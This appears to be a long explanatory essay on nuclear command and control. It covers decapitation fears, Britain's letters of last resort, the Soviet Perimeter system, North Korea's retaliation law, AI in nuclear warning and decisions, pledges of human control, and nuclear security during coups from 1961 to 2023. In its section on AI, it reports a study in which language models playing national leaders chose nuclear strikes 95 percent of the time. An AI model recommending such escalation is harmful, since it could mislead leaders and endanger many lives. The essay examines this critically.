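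In his 1981 article *Nuclear Decapitation*, John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution examined the command posts and communication links of the US nuclear force, whereas planners usually judged the force by how many of its thousands of warheads would survive an attack. He estimated that about 50 Soviet warheads would probably be enough to stop anyone from directing the force to a coherent purpose. If war looked certain, each side would therefore have a strong incentive to hit the other's command first, even if neither could destroy the other's weapons.

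In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken compared the president to a safety catch rather than a trigger. During a high alert, many commanders would have weapons ready and some means of firing them, and the leadership's main task would be to restrain them. An attacker who destroyed Washington would remove that restraint. Uncertainty about what the commanders would then do might deter a decapitation strike, but only because they might be able to fire without the president.

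In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) and later work, Bruce Blair argued that vulnerable command systems push leaders towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors indicate incoming missiles but before any have landed. Leaders who do not expect to survive an attack must decide within minutes, relying on satellite and radar data. Tight central control therefore reduces the risk of unauthorized use but increases the risk of a mistaken order.

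Decapitation has a drawback for the attacker, because it kills the people who could call off retaliation or agree to a ceasefire. But a state cannot count on its enemy to see this, so nuclear states have arranged for someone else to act if the leader dies.

### Successors, aircraft and sealed letters

The simplest fallback is a line of successors. Under a 1947 US law, the presidency passes from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, then to the president pro tempore of the Senate and then to cabinet members. Nearly all of them work in Washington, and after an attack the armed forces would have to find a survivor and confirm that this person was now president. Even a lesser emergency can cause confusion. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House until the vice president returned, although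 he was fourth in line.

Because aircraft are harder to hit than buildings, Strategic Air Command always had a plane in the air with a general and a battle staff on board from February 1961 to July 1990, under a programme called Looking Glass. Another aircraft stood ready for the president. The United States also replaced the warheads of a few Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters, which could broadcast launch orders from high above the earth if ground stations were destroyed. These systems preserved the ability to order retaliation, but the general's authority to do so still had to come from a surviving president or successor, or from advance permission like Eisenhower's.

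Britain has its prime minister decide in advance whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, where the crew keeps it in a safe. A captain who concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government opens the letter and follows its instructions. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter can reportedly tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or to join an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

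The public knows that these "letters of last resort" exist, but only the prime minister who wrote them knows their contents. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless killing can therefore order restraint without weakening deterrence, because an enemy must still allow for an order to retaliate. The letters have two weaknesses. The prime minister can't know the circumstances in which a captain will read them, and the captain must treat silence as evidence, as Eisenhower's Atlantic commander had to. A captain whose submarine remains hidden can at least listen for days before opening the safe. The missiles need no outside code, so until the safe is opened, only the crew's obedience prevents a launch.

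### Perimeter step by step

The Soviet General Staff, the country's highest military body, held the unlock codes, so lower commanders could not fire missiles on their own. If an attack had destroyed the General Staff, the missiles might have stayed in their silos. To prevent this, Soviet engineers in the 1970s designed a system called Perimeter, which some people called the Dead Hand. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described the system using interviews with Russians who had built and run it and with US officials who confirmed important details.

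Perimeter was semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis, according to Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), a blog post that quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson's Wired article of the same name. In Blair's account, the General Staff switched it on by sending a message containing part of the unlock code to a special radio station in the Moscow region. The station could then issue a launch order without the General Staff, so the leadership gave up some of its control before any attack had taken place.

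Once active, the system monitored a network of sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If these detected an explosion, the system checked for a working link to the leadership.

According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page that gives the same account as Thompson, what happened next depended on the link to the General Staff. If the link worked and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because its designers assumed that somebody was still alive to order a counterattack. If the link was dead, launch authority passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, skipping all the usual levels of command.

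The order then had to reach missiles thousands of kilometres apart, even though the attack would probably have wrecked normal communications. Blair explains that a buried low-frequency antenna would send it to communications rockets up to 600 miles away, which would record it and launch themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets would cross the missile fields and transmit the order and unlock codes directly to the missiles, which could then fire without action by their local crews. Even after the Soviet Union broke up, missiles in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, as well as in Russia, could be launched this way.

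The Soviet armed forces tested this last part on 13 November 1984. The radio station sent an order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, west of Kazakhstan. The rocket relayed it from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. US intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and they looked like a routine test. The test showed that the relay worked, but nobody could test the sensors or the rule about lost contact in a real nuclear attack.

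### How automatic it was

Blair wrote in 1993 that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. In his account, a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else was automated, including forming the launch order.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped perfect the system, is the main source for a different account. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic" and reports that it went on combat duty in 1985. According to Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich at length, the system gave the people in the bunker the authority to launch but did not launch missiles by itself. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it.

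In both versions, people switch the system on and staff the bunker, and the rockets and missiles need no crew once the order has gone out. The versions differ on whether the people in the bunker could refuse. That may have depended more on their training than on the equipment, since officers who had rehearsed the procedure many times, and whose instruments showed that Moscow had been destroyed, might have treated the decision as a mechanical step. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the recollections of a few insiders, so the dispute will probably last until Russia opens its archives.

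Even less is known about the system today. In 2009, Thompson said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the system was still in place but "on lower alert". Two years later General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was on combat duty. Neither statement shows whether the bunker crew still has the same role.

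### Whether Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch

Some of the people who built Perimeter argue that it made nuclear war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's account of his conversations with Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, who said the system was meant to keep an overeager Soviet leader from launching too soon. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. This mattered more after late 1983, when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders feared these missiles could reach Moscow in minutes.

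To illustrate the argument, suppose a leader thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake is ten times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, and that q is the probability that a warning is genuine. If waiting would make retaliation impossible, the leader does better to launch when q > 10 × (1 − q), or q above about 0.91. If a fallback would retaliate nine times out of ten, the expected harm from waiting is only a tenth as large, so the condition becomes 0.1 × q > 10 × (1 − q), or q above about 0.99. A leader who was 95 percent sure of an attack would launch without the fallback but wait with it.

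The argument is sound within limits, but there is little evidence that Perimeter worked this way. That evidence comes from people who built the system, and no published record shows a Soviet leader relying on it in a crisis. Perimeter also did not replace forces on high alert. Blair noted in 1993 that Russia still kept thousands of strategic warheads ready for immediate launch.

The best-known objection to Perimeter is that a doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it, an objection similar to Ellsberg's point about secret predelegation. As late as 2009, when Thompson described Perimeter to former CIA director James Woolsey, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." In The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson answers that Soviet officials worried that Americans who knew about the system could disable it, and that the Soviets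 had also built it "to deter themselves". Secrecy did not undermine that second purpose, because only Soviet leaders had to know about the system.

The other objection is that the system could launch by mistake. This would require both a misleading sign of an explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given crisis the first has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 100. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But they may not be independent, because a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow, or an accident with a Soviet weapon, could cause both at once. If half of the misleading signs came from events that also cut off contact, the chance would rise to about 1 in 2,000. The only safeguard left would then be the bunker crew, who would have little time and almost no outside information.

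Blair also saw a danger in US predelegation, which he regarded as an American doomsday machine that had less "technical gadgetry" but let more people order a launch. The Russian and American arrangements relied on much the same evidence: nuclear explosions at home and silence from the capital. An American commander could use other information to question that evidence, but could also misjudge it when no war was under way, because predelegation did not have to be switched on.

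### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea made its retaliation policy public in a law that its parliament adopted on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, with targets that include the enemy's command. South Korea had openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war. With this clause, North Korea warned Seoul and Washington that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike.

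The law does not define "automatically." It may refer to a machine like Perimeter, but it could equally mean a standing order to missile commanders, which would be much easier for a poor country to arrange. In that case the clause is a form of predelegation, and somebody below Kim needs to be able to fire.

The condition for launching is also looser than Perimeter's. The Soviet system required signs of a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff, whereas the North Korean law requires only that an attack put the command system in danger. A conventional strike on a headquarters or communications centre might be enough, even if the attacker did not intend to kill Kim. Publishing the rule makes it a better deterrent than a secret one, but its low threshold makes a war that begins with conventional weapons more dangerous.

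### Automated threats as a means of coercion

Perimeter and the North Korean law both provide for retaliation after an attack. A state could also announce an automatic response to deter others from resisting its own aggression. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fire automatically if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, although the Soviet Union had no such system.

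In theory, others may not believe a leader's threat to start a nuclear war, because a leader who would be destroyed in the war has little reason to start it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. Giving the decision to a computer might make the threat more believable, because the computer will carry out even a ruinous threat unless someone has programmed it to weigh the consequences.

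Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain, which are also the basis of their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would launch a weapon as soon as Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

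In the two surveys of the public, each person read about one kind of threat. The second survey dropped a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. The third study had only 117 participants, all Members of Parliament, so each read about both kinds of threat, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
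|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39 percent for both |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower; 20 percent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 percent | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

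The article reports that automation made threats more credible and people more willing to back down. The evidence from the public is firm on credibility but weaker on willingness to back down. MPs were less willing to defy Russia when the threat was automated, but they did not think an attack any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters. Each MP was also asked about both versions, which may have prompted a comparison that a single real threat would not.

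Even in the first survey, between 42 and 47 percent of people supported defying Putin. Automation also did not increase support for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so the threat provoked a less hostile reaction to Russia than the researchers had predicted.

Participants in the experiments knew for certain that Russia's system was on, which gave Russia an advantage it would not have in reality. A real government would have to persuade its enemies that it had given up control, and they would have good reason to suspect a hidden override. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump. Trump responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines closer to Russia. Medvedev's remark did not make Trump back down, though one online quarrel proves little about a real crisis.

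### AI in nuclear command

Few people want to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz point to two who have argued for such a system, the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. Since 2019 they have said that the United States needs a dead hand of its own because new missiles leave a president too little time to respond. Herbert Lin, a specialist in security and technology at Stanford University, was therefore slightly too strong in writing that no serious proposal to let a computer launch nuclear weapons had emerged (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*).

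Most current uses of AI are more modest. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) found that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. Two years earlier, they had argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks.

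Lin also thinks the risk of AI depends on its use, and is lower where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review its output, and someone can check that output against known facts. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets all these conditions, while recommending a response to an attack meets none. AI might even strengthen negative control, for example by helping to screen the people who handle weapons or to identify who is allowed to enter a site.

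Early warning is a harder case. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken a training tape for a real attack in November 1979, when someone loaded one into an American warning computer. A realistic tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Only someone who looked beyond the sensors could have recognized the error, so a better analysis of the same data would have made the false warning more convincing.

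The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, worries about uses of AI outside the formal command system. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argued that AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting could shape how leaders interpret a warning and judge an enemy's intentions. She wants every nuclear state to hold independent reviews that look for such influences. Older reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. Williams doubts that either assumption holds for AI.

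Evidence about how AI models behave in a crisis comes mostly from simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models playing national leaders resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. The article contends that fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. A model in a war game faces no consequences and may be following the drama of the scenario, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a real system would recommend a strike. It is still a good reason to check closely any list of options such models write for a president.

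### What governments have promised

Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control, but their promises cover different parts of the process. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers both the warning and the launch. France and Britain joined it in a similar statement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is narrower, but Scharre and Depp call it "a valuable first step". Russia has made no such pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

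The talks of autumn 2026 added broader but vaguer language. In China's account of a September meeting, reported in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI. Bessent added that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

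If Bessent's words are taken literally, a machine could make the decision as long as a person is somehow involved, but a remark in a television interview may not reflect what the leaders agreed. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

The United States also has a law on the subject, Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in force since December 2024. It declares as national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checking messages from command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section contains no explicit ban or penalty.

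Congress may adopt a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate version was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

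| Promise | Warning and options | Decision to use the weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy statement, 2022 | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| US and China, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| US law, December 2024 | No human role required | Assumes that the president decides | Positive human actions |
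| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | No ban on AI in nuclear targeting | AI prohibited | Left to general rules on military AI |
| Shenzhen talks, as Bessent described them | Not mentioned | A human involved in major operations | Not mentioned |

Most of these promises focus on the decision itself, and hardly anyone wants a machine to replace the president in making it. Lin describes a command chain that would satisfy many of them and still be alarming. Machines process the satellite and radar data, indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way, and recommend a response to the national leader. The leader decides, but has only the information the machines provide. People also tend to defer to computers, which psychologists call automation bias.

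The protection a human decision gives therefore depends on what else the person can consult. Suppose a leader would reject nine out of ten false recommendations after hearing from officers who had examined the raw data themselves, but only one in ten when relying on the system's own summary. Both arrangements keep a human in control, but the second lets through nine times as many mistaken orders. Perimeter's bunker crew was in the weaker position. They may have been free to refuse, but the system that gave them the authority to launch also supplied most of their evidence for using it.

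A promise that covered this problem would have to specify independent sources of warning and enough time to compare them. Other countries would find it hard to confirm that a state was keeping such a promise. Lin considers any international limit on AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable", because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. He expects more from restraint that each state adopts for its own safety. A government has good reason to want reliable warning whatever its rivals do, but it may also want a faster response. It can respond faster by removing the people who check the warning, while formally leaving the decision to the president.

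## Coups, mutinies and allied quarrels over nuclear weapons, 1961 to 2023

Codes, custody rules and launch procedures can separate proper orders from improper ones as long as everyone agrees who the lawful authority is. In a coup or a mutiny, people disagree about that. A rebel general may outrank the officer guarding a bomb, and the officer may not learn for days which side will govern.

*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects case studies of political turmoil in four nuclear states: France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan. In one of the book's commentaries, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan suggest that a narrow escape is evidence of safety if a safeguard designed for the purpose prevented disaster, but evidence of danger if luck did.

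### The test at Reggane, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. Far to the south, at Reggane in the Sahara, engineers were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. (Some accounts misdate the episode to 1960, the year of the first three.)

De Gaulle had authority over the device, but the people able to set it off were General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test unit, and engineers from France's Atomic Energy Commission. Thiry reported to Paris, but the base also came under the army's Sahara command, whose general sided with the rebels, so Thiry received opposite orders. Paris wanted the test as soon as possible. General Maurice Challe, a coup leader who knew Thiry from the air force, telephoned and asked him not to explode his little bomb but to "keep it for us, it will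 always be useful".

Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed the episode for the book, writes that Thiry hesitated for about a day. The engineers urged him to go ahead because the desert heat was threatening their instruments and they feared the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris. The base commander did not trust some of the armoured troops there, so he kept them out in the sun on the pretext of an exercise. By one account, the engineers sent an empty, heavily guarded convoy to the test tower while one of them drove the core there in a small Citroën. Thiry's team detonated the device at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The coup had collapsed about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggane knew.

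The explosion was a partial failure, with a yield of around 1 kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18. The engineer in charge of the device blamed heat and blowing sand, and said that in normal circumstances Thiry should have postponed the test.

A 1968 article claimed that France had set off the device to keep it from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins later dismissed the story after talking to former French officials. Tertrais accepts neither version. De Gaulle did bring the test forward within hours of hearing about the coup, but people who worked with him recalled that he wanted to show who was in charge. Fear of capture mattered more at the base than it did to de Gaulle. If it had been his main concern, he could have told the engineers to wreck the device immediately.

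The rebels could not easily have used the device as a weapon. The last steps of assembly ran automatically inside the test tower, and the device had no mechanism for being fired anywhere else. Nothing indicates that they planned the coup around it. Pauly and Sagan still find the episode alarming, since the outcome depended on one general who seriously considered the rebels' request. Gregory Giles, another commentator in the book, doubts that Thiry delayed much at all, because the device may not have been ready a day earlier. Most of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews given decades later, and the open French presidential archives contain no details. Later retellings such as Jadaliyya's draw on Tertrais, so they add little independent support.

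### China's nuclear sites in the Cultural Revolution

In China the lawful authority itself encouraged the disorder. In 1966 Mao Zedong called on young radicals, the Red Guards, to purge the Communist Party. The staff of the weapons factory in Qinghai province, where China also stored its warheads, soon split into rival factions. Early in 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie Rongzhen, the head of the weapons programme, had the group intercepted. In February troops killed 169 people while clearing radicals from a newspaper building in the provincial capital. Premier Zhou Enlai then imposed martial law on the province and put the army in charge of the factory.

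Wang Enmao, who led both the party and the army in Xinjiang and opposed the Red Guards, reportedly threatened to take over the Lop Nur test site unless Mao restrained them. Mao and the Central Military Commission had authority over the site, and the base's own staff had the ability to operate it, but Wang had troops nearby. He seems to have wanted leverage over Mao rather than a weapon to use. There is no record that he tried to carry out the threat.

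The evidence for the threat is weak. The introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais's book calls the threat indirect and dates it to around December 1966, while Mark Stokes's chapter on China dates it to February 1967. Neither passage quotes Wang.

Stokes also wrote that radical pressure inspired a test in October 1966, in which the new missile force fired a nuclear-armed missile over populated areas, and that some saw the test as unauthorized. In *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, Kulacki (2015) showed that Chinese histories contradict this. Zhou chaired the March 1966 meeting that decided on the test, before the Cultural Revolution began, and Mao approved the test. The leaders worried that Red Guards would delay it by commandeering the train carrying the warheads. Kulacki concedes that outsiders cannot check these official histories against the archives. His correction does not concern Wang's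 threat, but it is a reason to be cautious about other dramatic claims about the period.

By 1969 China had begun moving its main warhead store to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, far from the factory. Stokes thinks the unrest may have prompted the move, though fear of a Soviet attack could also explain it. Until 1979 an organization separate from the missile force held the warheads, so no missile commander had both missiles and warheads in peacetime.

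### Greece, Turkey and Azerbaijan, 1974 to 1990

In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Both countries belonged to NATO and had American nuclear weapons on their soil. American custodians held the weapons, and only the US president could authorize their use. But Greek and Turkish forces controlled the surrounding territory and flew some of the aircraft that would have carried the bombs. Some weapons in the region still had no coded locks. By later accounts, the Americans moved the bombs from allied alert aircraft back into storage.

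The United States was soon quarrelling with both allies. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office recounts that Greece withdrew its military from NATO because Washington would not press Turkey to leave Cyprus. Congress then suspended military aid to Turkey, which closed important American intelligence sites in response. The security of the weapons came up again at a White House meeting in mid-1975, where General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Turks had been behaving "responsibly". Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had earlier worried about Turkey's stability, and remained concerned even after General Lauris Norstad, a former NATO commander, denied a story that he had twice almost ordered all the weapons out.

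No public evidence shows that either ally tried to take a weapon in 1974 or 1975. This is only moderately reassuring, because part of the record is still secret.

According to Nikolai Sokov's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, Soviet bomber crews were about to fly nuclear weapons out of Azerbaijan during a nationalist uprising in January 1990 when a crowd blocked the runway of their airfield near Baku. The crews then heard that armed men were approaching in trucks or buses. The lead captain had an operator fire the aircraft's cannon into the concrete, moving the line of fire gradually towards the crowd until people scattered. The bombers took off at once. Sokov's main source was an anonymous participant, though a second person confirmed the outline.

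After this scare, the Soviet government withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons from almost all the smaller republics. The haste caused problems, including poor record-keeping and overcrowded storage sites. But by the summer of 1991, when the government in Moscow split, far fewer places had weapons that a local group might seize.

### Gorbachev's briefcase, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Crimea and tried to take over the government. They included Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. At 16:32 the residence lost its outside communications, and three officers looking after the president's "nuclear briefcase" in a nearby guesthouse saw their equipment fail.

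In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translated testimony that Russian prosecutors collected from the officers. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the outage would last 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. In Moscow, the colonel responsible for the system heard that a rockslide had damaged the cable. The next day the General Staff ordered the briefcase back to Moscow. Its keepers erased its memory and flew home with it.

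The briefcase, known as the Cheget, was a portable terminal through which the president could authorize a nuclear strike, but it could not launch anything by itself. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, the military held the enabling codes. Yazov had a second terminal, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had a third. Tsypkin counts both men as supporters of the coup.

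The plotters cut off Gorbachev's briefcase so that he could neither order a strike nor countermand one. Accounts conflict over what else they gained. Sokov argues that the other two terminals acquired full powers once the president's had been silent for long enough, an arrangement meant for a president killed in an attack. On his account, Yazov and Moiseyev could then have raised the alert level, and ordered retaliation if the warning system had reported incoming missiles. Sokov could not establish whether they could also have ordered a first strike.

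Tsypkin reports instead that operators in Moscow deactivated both remaining terminals. The colonel in charge testified that the whole command system was disabled without the president's terminal. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. In 1992, Time's *Where Is the Football?* reported that President Boris Yeltsin's terminal worked only together with the defence minister's. If that rule had also applied in 1991, Yazov could not have acted alone, but no source confirms that it applied then.

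The General Staff may not have needed a briefcase, so the dispute matters less than it seems. The head of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization. Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that top generals and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces. During the crisis, the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) reported a belief that the plotters had all the launch codes. Even if they had the codes, they still needed the officers below them to obey.

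According to Tsypkin, well-informed sources say that during the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the heads of the Soviet rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to keep the plotters' commands from reaching the strategic forces. General Yuri Maksimov of the rocket forces also recalled mobile missiles to their bases, either to reassure Washington or to keep their crews under supervision. Tsypkin suggests that top officers doubted the coup would succeed and feared revenge from Gorbachev or Yeltsin if it failed. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that key army units disobeyed the plotters and sided with the democratic opposition.

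Despite their resistance, some nuclear forces reportedly went on alert. Sokov interviewed a navigator from an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, who remembered crews loading nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft on the morning of 19 August, which he had never seen before. The crews received one envelope with arming codes and another with their targets, and waited an hour before the alert eased. A submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines also went on alert, including those at the pier. Each account rests on one man's memory, but if the navigator was right, the order bypassed Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force chief, who openly opposed the coup.

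The Soviet system treated a coup much like a decapitation strike. In both cases, contact with the president is lost and power passes to the next people in line, but in August 1991 those people had helped to cut him off. According to Sokov, this required the cooperation of only three officials: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

The coup failed within three days. On 2 September US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev who had controlled the weapons while he was detained and was not convinced by the answer, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2021). Gorbachev and Yeltsin took the president's bodyguards and communications away from the KGB, which made it harder to isolate a president. They left the three briefcases with the same three offices.

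### Incirlik without power, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Incirlik Air Base, which Turkish and American forces share, was one of the plotters' operational centres. It also held America's largest stockpile of nuclear weapons abroad, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coup attempt in Turkey raises a nuclear concern at US air base*. A tanker from Incirlik refuelled the jets that bombed the Turkish parliament. Officers and enlisted personnel recounted in *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016) that the base's Turkish commander asked the Americans for asylum and they refused. WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports that the authorities arrested him and 11 others.

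Only the US president could authorize use of the bombs, and American crews had custody of them, but Turkey controlled the airspace, the surrounding land and the electricity. According to Fortune (2016), the Turkish government sealed the base for several hours after the coup attempt, stopped flights and cut the power, and Erdogan's office said these measures would prevent a repeat of the violence. According to *Lights Out* (Rumbaugh, 2016), the base went without commercial power for eight days. It relied on generators.

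A spokesman for US European Command, quoted by Fighter Sweep, said there was no chaos at the base and "no attempt to challenge" American control of its assets. People who were there disputed the first claim, but no known evidence contradicts the second. The plotters were trying to seize the government in Ankara, and American bombs would not have helped them do it.

The safeguards at Incirlik were never put to the test. Storage vaults and coded locks would have delayed a thief, but a delay is useful only if help arrives in time. American reinforcements would have needed to cross Turkish airspace, which the government had just closed. If the Turkish government had wanted the bombs, it could have had days to work on them, though seizing them would have meant a confrontation with the United States.

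### Wagner's march, June 2023

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of Russia's Wagner mercenary company, began a mutiny. His men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove towards Moscow. President Vladimir Putin had the authority to use Russia's nuclear weapons, while the General Staff and a specialized custodial service had the ability to use them. Prigozhin demanded that Putin hand over Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, whose offices come with the second and third nuclear briefcases. Prigozhin never mentioned the briefcases in public, but if Putin had met his demand, the mutiny would have helped decide who held them.

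In July 2023 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told Reuters that Wagner fighters had reached Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage base, hoping to take small Soviet-era nuclear devices, but found the storage doors closed. Reuters could trace a Wagner convoy only to a point about 100 kilometres away. The White House said it had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. Neither statement settles the matter, because Budanov had a reason to make Russia look unstable and Washington had a reason to calm people. The mutiny ended after a day, when Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. The known evidence therefore points to a political settlement, and it has not been proven that the guards or locks at the base contributed.

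### Why nobody gained control

| Episode | Authority | Ability | What the challengers sought | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reggane, 1961 | De Gaulle | Thiry and the engineers | A delay, with the device as a possible bargaining chip | Thiry's decision and the coup's collapse |
| Xinjiang, 1966 or 1967 | Mao and the Central Military Commission | Test site staff | Leverage over Mao | No known attempt |
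| Greece and Turkey, 1974 | US president | American custodians and, for some weapons, allied aircrews | No known attempt on the weapons | Not tested; American custody |
| Baku, 1990 | Gorbachev | Military commanders and custodians | Probably the weapons | Cannon fire and a quick departure |
| Moscow, 1991 | Gorbachev | General Staff and the forces | Gorbachev's removal from the chain of command | Reluctant commanders and the coup's collapse |
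| Incirlik, 2016 | US president | American crews | No known attempt on the weapons | Not tested; American custody |
| Wagner, 2023 | Putin | General Staff and custodians | New military leaders; perhaps nuclear devices | A political deal |

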